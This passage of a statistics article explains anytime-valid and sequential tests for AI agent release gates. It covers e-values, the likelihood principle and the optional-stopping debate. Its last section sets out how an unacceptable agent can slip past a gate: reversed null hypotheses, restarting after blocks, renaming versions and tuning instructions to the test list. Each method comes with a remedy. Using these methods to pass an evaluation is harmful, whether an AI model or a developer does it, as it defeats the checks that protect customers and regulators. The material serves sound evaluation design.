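If the company stops at trial 112, the anytime-valid test releases about 79% of agents with a 10% failure rate, compared with 91% for the fixed-sample test. To release 90% of them, the company has to be willing to run up to 157 trials. Such an agent then takes about 77 trials on average, well below 112, because most releases come early. But nearly all unacceptable agents use the full 157 trials unless the company stops testing them sooner.

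Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, measured the disadvantage relative to a group sequential design with O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds. They simulated trials of a treatment that raised the success rate from 30% to 45%, with up to 200 patients in each group and a Type I error limit of 2.5%. Power in the table below is the probability of detecting the improvement.

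| Looks | Method | Type I error | Power | Average patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | E-process | 0.8% | 68.6% | 154 |
| 5 | Group sequential | 2.5% | 87.0% | 150 |
| 20 | E-process | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| 20 | Group sequential | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |

With 20 looks, the e-process had about 14 percentage points less power and needed essentially as many patients. The loss of power depended heavily on the size of the effect. It was only 2 points when the treatment raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, but 24 points when it raised the rate from 30% to 40%. Power also depended on the stake. In the main example, the best stake gave 72% power, while one about a third as large gave only 12%.

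Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the comparison reverses if the investigators look after every pair of patients, with 75% power for the e-process and only 10% for the group sequential test. This result isn't credible. They had tuned the group sequential test to a Type I error of 2.5%, but its Type I error in that comparison is 4.3%, so something evidently went wrong with the tuning. The usual normal approximation gives an O'Brien–Fleming boundary about 86% power in this trial, even with continuous looks.

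Much of the e-process's disadvantage comes from designing it for a trial that could continue indefinitely. The e-process in the table used only about half of its permitted Type I error, partly because the trial ended at 200 patients per group and the threshold also allowed for false positives after that.

A bettor with a deadline should bet differently from one who is maximizing long-run growth. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen, 2026) gives the example of a bettor who has 12 units, needs 20, and has one even-money bet left. If the success probability is 80%, staking 60% of the bettor's wealth is best for long-run growth, but a win would leave them with only 19.2 units. Any stake of more than two-thirds gives them an 80% chance of reaching the target.

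Baas and colleagues computed the best stakes for betting-based tests in trials with pass/fail results and at most 50 patients. These tests make riskier bets when the evidence is building more slowly than planned and more cautious bets when it is ahead. The team compared them with a standard adaptive design that stops when the final verdict is nearly certain. Stakes chosen for long-run growth gave less power than the standard design. Stakes chosen to maximize power gave more, but with little chance of finishing early. Another version matched the standard design on both power and average sample size. All the betting versions kept their error guarantee whenever sampling stopped.

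*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), by Nick Koning and Sam van Meer, shows that any fixed-sample test can be made anytime-valid without changing its verdict at the planned end. The construction tracks the original test's chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis given the results so far, which is the same quantity the conditional error principle uses. For the 112-trial test, this chance starts at 4.7% and is 29.5% after three failures in forty trials. Dividing the current chance by 4.7% gives a bettor's wealth, which starts at 1 and has grown to 6.3 by that point. The wealth reaches its maximum of about 21 only when a release is certain, and falls to zero at the sixteenth failure.

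A company using this version loses no power at trial 112, but it can release an agent early only once the remaining trials can't change the verdict. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* shows that the methods behind adaptive designs are formally equivalent to anytime-valid tests. Clinical statisticians who used the conditional error principle were already making this kind of bet, though they didn't describe it in gambling terms.

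A group sequential test is therefore the better choice if the company will look at the data five times and then stop. An e-process suits a company that expects to watch the count continuously and can't say when it will stop.

### What the company still has to fix

The company doesn't have to declare the number of looks, their dates, the maximum number of trials or its reason for stopping. It does have to settle four other things first, and the example of forty trials with three failures shows how much each matters. After those forty trials, the bettor's wealth is 9.8, a little under half of the amount needed for a release.

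The odds come from the null hypothesis. As with the SPRT, raising the unacceptable rate from 20% to 25% after the fortieth trial would be enough to trigger an immediate release.

Changing one score from a failure to a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.125/0.5 = 2.25. If someone reviews the three failures and rescores one as a pass, the wealth goes from 9.8 to 22, which is enough for a release. Reviewing doubtful scores is reasonable, but the reviewers need to follow rules written beforehand and preferably shouldn't know the running total.

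The company also has to decide which data enter the test. Leaving out one failed trial, perhaps because the test server was slow that day, doubles the wealth. Choosing the tasks as testing proceeds causes a subtler problem. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that arbitrary sampling can't be used to test average performance. An agent might fail 20% of its customers' tasks but only 5% of the easy ones, and the wealth of a bettor who sees only easy tasks will grow. That bettor has correctly refuted the claim that the agent fails at least 20% of the tasks it was given, but not the same claim about all its customers' tasks. To test the average over all tasks, the company can draw each one at random from a list fixed in advance.

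Finally, the bettor must choose each stake before seeing the result being bet on, though the stake may depend on every earlier result. A bettor who could choose afterwards would bet everything on the passes and nothing on the failures, and would reach 20 units at the fourteenth pass, however bad the agent was. The weights in a mixture may likewise depend on earlier results but not on the current one.

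Ville's inequality also covers only one bettor who starts with one unit. Someone who drops a losing bet and starts again with a new unit gets another chance, of up to 5%, of falsely rejecting the null hypothesis.

The company can release an agent as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and the limit on false releases holds even if the wealth later falls to 5. But Ramdas and colleagues note that the highest wealth so far isn't itself an e-process. The company can combine its evidence with a later experiment by multiplying the current wealth by the new bettor's winnings, but it can't use the earlier peak in this way. One divided by the peak is a p-value that stays valid under continuous checking.

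### Choosing alpha after the data

All of these tests fix alpha at the start, but a company might sometimes want to choose it later. The evidence could turn out much stronger than 5% requires, or a customer could want the agent for a more dangerous job, where a false release would do more harm. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) gives both kinds of reason. In the usual theory, a result that barely meets the 5% level justifies the same decision as one that passes it easily.

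Choosing alpha after seeing an ordinary p-value breaks the test's error-rate guarantee. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, considers an analyst who claims the 1% level if the p-value is 1% or less, and otherwise uses the 5% level. Because a stronger claim does more harm if it is wrong, each false rejection can be weighted by one divided by its claimed level, which gives a weight of 100 at the 1% level and 20 at the 5% level. With any alpha fixed in advance, the average weight per true null hypothesis is at most 1. This analyst falsely rejects 1% of true nulls at the 1% level and another 4% at the 5% level, for an average weight of 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8.

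An e-value keeps this average at or below 1 however the analyst chooses the level. The analyst may reject at any level alpha for which the e-value is at least 1/alpha, so the weight of a false rejection is never more than the e-value, whose average is at most 1. Koning proved the converse, that every method with this guarantee amounts to comparing an e-value with 1/alpha. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the link between e-values and data-dependent thresholds to earlier work by Katsevich and Ramdas on testing many hypotheses at once, and Peter Grünwald developed the theory for single tests. Chugg and colleagues show that the admissible rules, those that no other rule improves on, must be based on e-values.

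This guarantee holds on average, not separately at each level the company might choose. For example, if the company chooses the 1% level only when the evidence is strong enough for a release, it releases all the unacceptable agents for which it chooses that level, not at most 1% of them. Koning considered requiring the error rate to be correct separately at each chosen level, and found that this leaves no useful test. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents the average as a natural definition but says there may be others.

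If the company never uses an alpha above 10% for the release gate, each false release has a weight of at least 10 in the average, so false releases can't happen more than 10% of the time. A company that chooses between 5% and 10% after seeing the data is therefore guaranteed only the 10% limit. With three failures in forty trials, one more pass would raise the wealth to 11.0 and allow a release at the 10% level.

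Choosing a stricter level afterwards is safer. If the company has set 5% as its maximum and stops with a wealth of 100, it can report a rejection at the 1% level, perhaps to the customer with the dangerous job. It has to use its wealth when it stops. If alpha were fixed in advance, it could use an earlier peak, but the proof for a level chosen afterwards requires the average e-value to be at most 1, and the average of the peaks can be higher.

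## Does the evidence depend on why the experimenter stopped?

An error rate depends on what the tester would have done with other data. But many statisticians, most of them Bayesians, think the reason for stopping has no bearing on the evidence that the collected data provide.

Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips published the standard example in 1976. An experimenter tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the alternative is that it favours heads.

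If the experimenter planned twelve tosses, the p-value is the chance of nine or more heads in twelve, which is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the p-value is the chance that the third tail comes on the twelfth toss or later. That happens when the first eleven tosses include at most two tails, which has probability 67/2,048, or 3.3%. So the same tosses give a significant result at the 5% level under the second plan but not the first.

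The p-value for the release gate also depends on the stopping plan. Three failures in forty trials give a p-value of 2.8% if the company planned to run forty trials, but 0.9% if it planned to stop at the third failure and that failure came at trial 40.

### The likelihood principle

The likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. If θ is the coin's chance of landing heads, the two plans give:

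Twelve tosses planned: 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

Stop at the third tail: 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

The 220 is the number of ways to place three tails among twelve tosses. The 55 is smaller because the last toss has to be a tail, which leaves two tails to place among eleven. Neither number involves θ, so each cancels in the ratio of the data's probabilities under two values of θ. Under either plan, the data are 4.8 times as probable for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time as for a fair coin.

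The likelihood principle holds that all the evidence an observation provides about an unknown quantity θ lies in the likelihood function (Tokdar, *Notes 9. The Likelihood Principle*). Two experiments whose likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor should therefore lead to the same conclusions about θ. This implies the stopping rule principle, under which the reason for ending an experiment is irrelevant to the evidence about θ.

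The same cancellation happens in experiments that don't involve coins. The probability of a whole experiment is the product of the probabilities of each result and each decision to continue or stop. If the experimenter bases those decisions only on the results so far, their probabilities are the same for every value of θ, so they cancel.

There are exceptions when the reason for stopping is itself informative. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, who presented the Bayesian case to psychologists in 1963, imagined a researcher counting the lions that drink at a watering hole. Lions chase the researcher away before any of them drinks. The recorded count is zero, but the reason for stopping is substantial evidence about the lions. Similarly, if a company ends a test because its agent crashed the server and doesn't count the crash as a failure, the score omits evidence about the agent.

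Bayesian methods satisfy the stopping rule principle as long as the prior doesn't depend on the stopping rule. A Bayesian multiplies the prior odds on two hypotheses by the Bayes factor to get the posterior odds. The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio with any unknown parameters averaged over a prior distribution. For example, someone who began by thinking every value of θ equally likely would now give a 4.6% probability that the coin favours tails, whichever plan the experimenter had.

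Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded that it is entirely proper to collect data "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience". Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The likelihood principle*, the standard book-length defence, thought it very strange that a frequentist couldn't analyse a given set of data without knowing the stopping rule. Savage objected to this dependence because the design of a sequential experiment is what the experimenter intended to do, and only the experimenter knows that intention.

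Allan Birnbaum gave a more formal argument in 1962. Suppose a laboratory picks one of two instruments at random, one precise and one crude, and gets the precise one. Most statisticians would judge the measurement by the instrument that made it, without averaging over the other. Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts this, and also accepts that irrelevant details of the data can be ignored, has to accept the likelihood principle. Deborah Mayo disputes the proof. Birnbaum himself had turned against the principle by 1969, because it gave no way to control the probability of misinterpreting data.

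### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

The usual counterexample uses normally distributed data with a known standard deviation. The experimenter keeps sampling until the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. This is certain to happen eventually, even if the true mean is zero, by the law of the iterated logarithm. The ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, so the experimenter is in effect sampling until the interval excludes zero.

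A Bayesian with a flat prior, who treats all possible means from minus infinity to infinity as equally likely, calculates the same interval and also ignores the stopping rule. So if the true mean is zero, this Bayesian is certain to end up 95% confident in a range that excludes zero.

Peter Armitage raised the problem at a meeting with Savage in 1959. He said that if an experimenter deliberately stops when the data have moved far enough from his hypothesis, then "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." David Cox wrote in 1977 that this example alone was enough to refute the likelihood principle.

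Mayo (2014), in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, collects these remarks and rejects the complaint about private intentions. An experimenter's intentions determine the stopping rule, as they determine every other feature of the design, but the rule changes which results the experiment can produce. If the experimenter will stop only at a significant result, no possible outcome counts in favour of the null hypothesis. Savage was repeating an argument of George Barnard's, which Barnard had already abandoned by the 1959 meeting.

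Mayo also recalls that her colleague I. J. Good liked to say a user of significance tests could cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when he is ahead. She replied that users of these tests have to report the effect of the stopping rule, whereas a Bayesian is free to ignore it. She suggested that the Bayesian might therefore be the one who is allowed to cheat, which Good said he had never considered.

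Berger and Wolpert accept that the experimenter in this example, without dishonesty, makes the Bayesian perceive a nonzero mean, but they maintain that the Bayesian is misled only from a frequentist viewpoint. Mayo finds this admission striking.

The release gate shows the same effect with a prior that many people would think harmless. Suppose the company starts by considering every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and releases the agent as soon as the probability that the rate is above 20% falls below 5%. With this prior, that probability after n trials equals the ordinary p-value for the same number of failures in n + 1 trials. After three failures in forty trials, for example, the probability is 2.4%.

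The company is therefore doing almost the same thing as checking a p-value after every trial, except that it releases each agent one trial sooner. By trial 30, it has released 10.3% of agents with a 20% failure rate, whereas checking the p-value would have released 8.6%. If it kept testing without a limit, it would eventually release all of them.

### Proper priors and the 1/k bound

A Bayesian can reply that the 10.3% describes agents that fail exactly 20% of the time, and that the company's prior gives this exact rate a probability of zero. The company releases each agent only when the probability that it is unacceptable is below 5%. So if the failure rates of the agents that come to the gate were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, fewer than 5% of the released agents would be unacceptable, however often the company looked.

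This reply holds only for a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1. Under such a prior, the average of a hypothesis's posterior probability over all the data that might arrive equals its prior probability. Someone who gives a hypothesis a 50% probability therefore can't be certain that any stopping rule will raise it to 95%, and they can give that outcome a probability of at most 50/95, or about 53%. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld developed this argument in 1996. It doesn't cover a flat prior over an infinite range, which isn't proper.

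Bayesians also reply that anyone who takes the null hypothesis seriously should give it some probability of its own, a point the statistician Stephen Senn made in answer to Mayo. A Bayesian with a lump of prior probability on zero is cautious in every analysis, whereas a frequentist adjusts only after optional stopping. Senn compared the frequentist's criticism to calling a driver reckless for not checking the weather before deciding whether to wear a seatbelt, when the driver always wears one.

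To calculate the size of this caution, suppose the null hypothesis is that the mean is exactly zero. Under the alternative, the mean has a normal prior centred on zero, with the same standard deviation as a single observation.

| Observations | Bayes factor for an average 1.96 standard errors from zero | Standard errors needed for 20 to 1 against the null |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 to 1 against the null | 3.04 |
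| 169 | 1.9 to 1 for the null | 3.35 |
| 900 | 4.4 to 1 for the null | 3.58 |

A barely significant result in a large sample is therefore evidence *for* the null hypothesis, a conflict that Lindley described in 1957. The last column shows why continuing to sample doesn't help the experimenter. The threshold for a Bayes factor of 20 grows roughly like √(ln n), faster than the largest excursions under the null hypothesis, which grow like √(2 × ln(ln n)), so the threshold becomes harder to reach as the sample grows.

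An experimenter who chooses when to stop has only a limited chance of finding strong evidence for a false hypothesis. If one of two fully specified hypotheses is true, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever favours the false one by k to 1 is at most 1/k, by the same reasoning as Ville's inequality. Edwards, Lindman and Savage gave a version for posterior probabilities. An experimenter who tries to drive the posterior probability of a true hypothesis down to 1% will fail 99 times out of 100, no matter how much data they collect.

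### Testing the bound

The bound requires that one of the two hypotheses is true and that the true one specifies a single value for every parameter. Sanborn and Hills simulated cases where these conditions fail, with experimenters who check the evidence after each observation and stop as soon as support for their favoured hypothesis reaches a target.

Their first example compares a coin that lands heads 75% of the time with one that lands heads 25% of the time. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio by three and each tail divides it by three, so only the lead of heads over tails matters. A lead of three gives 27 to 1, the first value above 10 to 1. If the experimenter is flipping the 75% coin but wants 10-to-1 evidence for the other one, they succeed about 4% of the time, well below the 10% limit.

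If the coin is actually fair, neither hypothesis is true. A fair coin is certain to give heads a lead of three at some point, and equally certain to give tails one. In the simulation, each of two rival experimenters was almost certain to get 10-to-1 evidence for their own side within 100,000 tosses. Even when they could stop only between toss 20 and toss 200, each reached 100 to 1 more than half the time. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is closer to the 75% hypothesis, but the experimenter who favoured the 25% hypothesis still got 10-to-1 evidence for it more than half the time. (The exact chance, with no limit on the number of tosses, is (0.45/0.55)³, or 55%.)

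Sanborn and Hills found the same pattern in the more realistic problem of determining whether forgetting follows an exponential or a power-law curve. They gave each simulated participant twenty items to recall at each of five delays, and generated the data from an equal blend of the two curves. An experimenter who could stop anywhere between 20 and 200 participants got 100-to-1 evidence for the favoured curve in more than half of the experiments. With fixed samples, 10-to-1 evidence for each curve appeared more than a third of the time, and optional stopping nearly doubled an experimenter's chances of getting it for the favoured curve. When both hypotheses are wrong, then, even a fixed sample produces misleading evidence, but optional stopping makes it more common and lets the experimenter choose which hypothesis it supports.

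At the release gate, the equivalent of the fair coin is an agent that fails about 14.5% of the time, because at that rate the SPRT's ratio has no tendency to rise or fall. With unlimited testing, a seller would be certain to reach a ratio of 20 in the agent's favour at some point, and a rival would be certain to reach 20 against it. The gate's 5% limit still holds, because it covers only agents that fail at least 20% of the time. But a customer would be wrong to take the seller's ratio as proof that the agent fails 10% of the time.

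The bound can also fail when one of the hypotheses is composite, meaning it covers a range of values. Sanborn and Hills compared a fair coin with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely.

When the coin was fair, experimenters who wanted to show that it was biased succeeded no more often than the bound allows. But if it landed heads 55% of the time, the bound no longer limited how often experimenters could find strong evidence for the false hypothesis. Within 200 tosses, an experimenter seeking 10-to-1 evidence that the coin was fair was more likely to succeed than one seeking 10-to-1 evidence that it was biased. The composite hypothesis that the coin is biased spreads its probability over many rates of heads that fit the data badly, so a slightly biased coin at first looks more like a fair one. With enough tosses the evidence favours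 bias, but an experimenter who prefers the fair coin can stop before then.

Evidence against a fair coin can also build up faster than evidence for one. Seven heads in a row are enough for evidence of 10 to 1 against fairness, while evidence of 10 to 1 in favour takes more than 150 tosses. The results were similar for a Bayesian version of the t-test, the usual test for a difference in means. Evidence against a true null hypothesis stayed within the bound, but evidence for a false null hypothesis exceeded it when the real effect was small.

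This matters less for false releases than for some other uses, because the limit of 1/k holds for every failure rate covered by the gate's composite null hypothesis. It matters more when someone is trying to show that a new agent is no worse than an old one, because the conclusion they want can be the null hypothesis.

### Rouder's defence

Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, argues that all of this reasoning applies the wrong standard. Sanborn and Hills ask how often various Bayes factors appear when a given hypothesis is true, whereas a Bayesian asks how probable each hypothesis is given the observed data. If the posterior odds are 3.5 to 1 in favour of the null hypothesis, then among experiments that end with those odds, the null should be true 3.5 times as often as the alternative.

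Rouder checked this by simulating 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations. Of the experiments with odds close to 3.5 to 1 for the null, 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6. He then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. Odds of 10 to 1 became much more common, but the odds still matched the actual ratio of experiments without an effect to experiments with one. They also matched when he stopped at p < 0.05, even though 11.5% of the experiments with no effect came out significant under that rule.

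The agents released at trial 22 with one failure show why this works. The table compares a company that planned 22 trials with one that also checked its results at trial 14.

| Plan | Share of 10% agents with this outcome | Share of 20% agents with this outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 trials | 24.1% | 4.1% | 5.9 |
| Looks at 14, 22 and 30 | 15.3% | 2.6% | 5.9 |

The early look removes agents whose only failure would have come after trial 14. It removes the same fraction of good and bad agents, 8/22, so the ratio of good to bad among those that remain is unchanged.

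Rouder accepts that when neither model is true, an experimenter who samples for long enough can always reach 10 to 1 for the preferred model. He simulated data with no effect and compared two wrong hypotheses, a small positive effect and a small negative one. Stopping at 10 to 1 for the positive effect made that result twice as likely as 10 to 1 for the negative one. He argues that comparing two badly wrong models gives no useful information under any stopping rule, and that analysts are responsible for choosing sensible models.

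That is logically right, but an analyst may not know that both models are wrong. When they are, optional stopping lets the experimenter choose the direction of the error, which a fixed sample would leave to chance.

### Priors for convenience

When a hypothesis covers a range of values, Rouder's check draws the true value from the prior in each simulated experiment. de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, object that most Bayesians in practice don't believe their priors in this sense. They use default priors chosen for their mathematical properties or to simplify the calculation.

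The default prior in the Bayesian t-test is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. In one example, a fertiliser is tested on corn that normally grows to two metres. The prior gives a probability of more than one in twenty that the fertiliser will add at least six metres, while a normal distribution with the same scale gives about one in a billion.

Jeffreys' prior is a common choice for a coin's bias. It puts ten times as much probability within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as on the range from 0.49 to 0.51. de Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would accept a small bet that was favourable under it, and most said no.

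De Heide and Grünwald then repeated Rouder's experiment with a fixed true effect. Wheat grew to a mean height of 100 centimetres with the old fertiliser and 130 centimetres with the new one, with a standard deviation of 100 centimetres. With ten observations, the reported odds were slightly off. When the experimenter could stop once the odds reached 10 to 1, up to a maximum of 25 observations, the reported odds were on average well above the real ones. So optional stopping makes the result depend more on the prior. They point out that even Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective Bayesian statistics, called any initial opinion "only vaguely acceptable" and wanted to know what happened when it changed a little.

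Some default priors cause a more basic problem because they depend on the design. A popular prior for regression depends on the doses the experimenter gives the plants. If the experimenter planned for forty pots but analyzes the data after twenty-three, it isn't clear whether to use the prior for forty pots or for twenty-three, and the two priors give different answers.

Jeffreys' prior depends on the stopping rule, so it can lead to different conclusions from the same nine heads and three tails. If the plan was to toss the coin twelve times, the posterior probability that it favours tails is about 4%. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the probability is 2.5%. A Bayesian who uses Jeffreys' prior in this way violates the likelihood principle, as does the frequentist who gets a different p-value under each plan.

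de Heide and Grünwald don't claim that every default fails. The usual prior for an unknown spread, for instance, keeps the odds accurate under optional stopping whatever the true spread is. For someone who really believes the prior, they accept Rouder's conclusion, with the warning that optional stopping makes errors in the prior matter more.

### Belief, policy and what a reader may ask for

People disagree partly because they treat three questions as one: what to believe about this agent, how often the gate is wrong, and what evidence a reader is entitled to demand.

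A customer wants to know whether the agent released at trial 22 with one failure is acceptable. If half the agents that come to the gate are acceptable, with a 10% failure rate, and half are unacceptable, with a 20% rate, the chance that this one is unacceptable is about 14%. If only one in ten is acceptable, the chance is 60%. The stopping rule doesn't affect either number. It does affect the gate's error rate, which is 4.8% with one look and 8.6% with three, but that rate isn't the probability that this agent is unacceptable. The Bayesians are right about the customer's question, provided that the prior describes the agents that actually arrive.

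A regulator may instead want to know how often the gate releases agents that fail 20% of the time. That frequency depends on the stopping rule, whether or not the evidence does. A contributor to *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* (2018), a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, similarly argues that the option to stop early doesn't change the interpretation of a Bayesian's numbers, but makes a wrong conclusion more likely than watching the same data to a fixed end.

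Bayesians can calculate error rates too. In simulations by Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues, which de Heide and Grünwald discuss, an experimenter made at least 20 observations and stopped once the odds from a Bayesian t-test reached 7 to 1 either way. When the true effect was at least 0.3 standard deviations, the experimenter missed it less than 4% of the time. With a threshold chosen to give the desired error rates, the test also needed considerably fewer observations on average than an ordinary t-test. De Heide and Grünwald warn against assuming that other Bayes factors will do as well, especially those for comparing two proportions, such as the failure rates of an old agent and a new one.

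The real disagreement between the two sides is over what a reader may demand. Mayo holds that a claim is well supported only if the test would probably have exposed it if it were false. In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), she says that counting the looks at the data still has a purpose after the data are in, because it makes the reported p-value a relevant assessment of the inference. Berger and Wolpert would say that a reader with the full data and a prior needs nothing more.

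Their answer holds for a reader who is sure that one of the two models is right. A reader who doubts this has reason to ask for more, since Sanborn and Hills's simulations show how much an experimenter can gain from choosing when to stop if both models are wrong. Sanborn and Hills recommend recalculating the Bayes factor with a range of priors, but this doesn't help if every prior leaves out the truth. The reader can also reasonably ask for the stopping rule. Rouder suggests that experimenters state it before they collect data, even though he thinks it makes no difference to the evidence.

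For the release gate, a company can give the customer and the regulator the same likelihood ratio, which compares a 10% failure rate against 20%. The ratio is an e-process, so a declared release threshold of 20 gives the regulator a limit of 5% on the probability of release if the true failure rate is 20%. It is also a Bayes factor, so the customer can multiply their own prior odds between those two rates by it.

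## How can an unacceptable AI system pass a release gate through choices about stopping?

The release gate's 5% limit applies to one test of one agent, on trials that represent its customers' tasks, with "the agent is unacceptable" as the claim to be rejected. A company that changes any of these conditions, even in good faith, can follow its stopping boundaries exactly and still release agents with a 20% failure rate much more than 5% of the time.

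### Presuming that the agent is acceptable

Suppose the company reverses its hypotheses. The null hypothesis is now that the agent fails 10% of the time or less, and the company releases the agent unless the test rejects that hypothesis. After ten trials, three failures give a p-value of 7.0% and four give 1.3%, so the company blocks an agent only if it fails at least four times. An agent with a 20% failure rate has an 88% chance of failing three times or fewer and being released.

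The table compares this gate with one that presumes the agent is unacceptable. Each row is a fixed-sample test at the 5% level.

| Trials | Reversed gate blocks at | 20% agents released, reversed gate | 20% agents released, original null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 4 failures | 88% | 0% |
| 40 | 8 failures | 44% | 2.8% |
| 112 | 18 failures | 12% | 4.7% |

After a single trial, the reversed gate releases even an agent that always fails, because one failure has a p-value of 10%. After ten trials, it releases 17% of the agents that fail half the time. The reversed test keeps its Type I error below 5%, but a Type I error now means blocking an acceptable agent. Nothing limits false releases, which become more common as the company collects less data. A developer who wants a release therefore has an incentive to stop as soon as possible. With the original null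 hypothesis, no agent can pass before trial 14.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) studies the same mistake in model updates. A company may want a new model to be worse than the old one by no more than a small tolerance on each of several slices (subsets of the tasks, such as one language or one customer group). One rule releases the update unless some slice shows significant harm. A non-inferiority test releases it only if the data show that every slice is within the tolerance. In a simulation with 32 slices and 512 examples in each, one slice was slightly beyond the tolerance. The first rule released the harmful update 99.7% of the time, and the non-inferiority test released it 2.6% of the time.

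With a single slice, the first rule's figure was 92.7%. The figure rises with the number of slices because the rule corrects for multiple testing, which makes harm harder to establish in each slice. This correction normally makes a test more cautious, but here it makes the rule less cautious. The simulated harm exceeded the tolerance of 0.02 by only 0.002, so few users would have noticed it. But Zhang and colleagues also calculate a case with a true loss of 0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. The first rule releases that update 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the non-inferiority test.

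At least one gate in commercial use recommends releasing a new version unless there is enough evidence that it is worse. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an Italian consulting firm uses to assess software that answers questions from a client's documents. Its statistical check estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. By default, it blocks the new version if that probability is at least 80%, sends it to a human reviewer if it is at least 50%, and otherwise recommends release. In simulation, the check promoted between 22% and 35% of worse versions even with a stricter threshold for review. With no test cases, the default prior would put the probability of such a drop at about 47%, which is low enough for release. A separate rule in the framework prevents release when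 there is no evidence, but it does not prevent release when there is very little.

The remedy is to take as the null hypothesis that the system is unacceptable, so that too little data blocks the release. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) applies the same principle to missing data, with a release gate that counts an unmeasured check as failed. The drawback is that such a test can block every update. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on models that recognise handwritten digits, the non-inferiority test kept the old model every time because there was too little data to show that any update was safe.

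### Starting again after a block

A company that blocks an agent can throw away the results and test the same agent again from zero. If each attempt has a 5% chance of releasing an unacceptable agent, the chance that at least one of several attempts does so is

1 − 0.95^k

for k attempts. That is 23% for five attempts and 40% for ten. With the SPRT, which takes about 51 trials on average for an agent with a 20% failure rate, a company that kept restarting would get its release after about 1,000 trials on average. For an agent that runs automatically, that could be a night's work.

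The company can also pass the gate by restarting the test after every failure until it gets 25 passes in a row. At a 20% failure rate, this takes about 1,300 trials on average, and the company can then report 25 passes out of 25.

Continuing the same test is far less dangerous than restarting it, because the earlier losses still count and the chance of ever releasing such an agent stays below 5.6%. A company that restarts may run no more trials than one that continues, but it discards the earlier evidence against the agent. So if the agent hasn't changed, the company should add new trials to the old record.

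If it really needs separate attempts, they have to share one error limit. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set out how to do this for AI systems that propose changes to themselves. If the total limit is 5%, one of their schedules gives attempt number k a limit of 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts there are. Applied to the betting version of the release gate, they give:

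| Attempt | Error limit | Wealth needed for release | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 240 | 47 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 400 | 51 |

A company that knows it will make at most five attempts could instead give each one a limit of 1%, which requires 40 trials without a failure.

Wu and colleagues require the tester to reserve an attempt's share of the limit before seeing its first result, and to count failed and interrupted attempts. Otherwise, if the software crashed during a bad run, the tester could start again without using any of the limit.

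It isn't known how often AI companies restart a failed gate to get a pass, but an ordinary instruction can lead to it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by trial and error, has a checklist for promoting a new version that tells teams to "re-evaluate" if the evaluation has too few examples. A team that adds examples to the existing ones is extending its test and needs a suitable stopping rule, but it would be restarting the test if it discarded the first set because it looked bad.

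### Repairing the agent and testing it again

A developer may reply that the agent has changed since the block. If so, the old failures came from an agent that no longer exists, and a gate that counted them forever would make fixing the agent pointless. But a developer could also change one word of the agent's instructions, give it a new version number and claim a fresh start.

A good repair makes the next version more likely to be acceptable, but it doesn't reduce the gate's error rate for versions that are still unacceptable. If a developer submits five unacceptable versions, there is a 23% chance that the gate releases at least one, whether the developer worked hard on each or merely renamed it. The gate releases 5% of agents that fail 20% of the time and 90% of those that fail 10% of the time. If half of all repairs reduce the failure rate from 20% to 10%, about one in twenty of the agents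 that pass after a repair will be unacceptable. If one repair in ten succeeds, a third will be unacceptable, and if none succeeds, all of them will be.

The retest also needs new tasks. Suppose an agent fails 22 of 112 tasks, and the developer writes special instructions for ten of the 22. The agent now fails 12 tasks on the same list and passes the gate, which allows 15 failures. It may still fail 20% of the tasks that customers bring.

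Zhang and colleagues treat a repair after a failed gate as a new statistical attempt, which requires either new data or a sequential design declared beforehand. The developer can still study the old failures, which are often the best guide to what needs fixing. If the company wants to limit its chance of ever releasing an unacceptable version, it has to divide that limit among all the attempts. A change too small to affect the agent's behaviour is not a reason to discard the old results.

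### Testing many candidates

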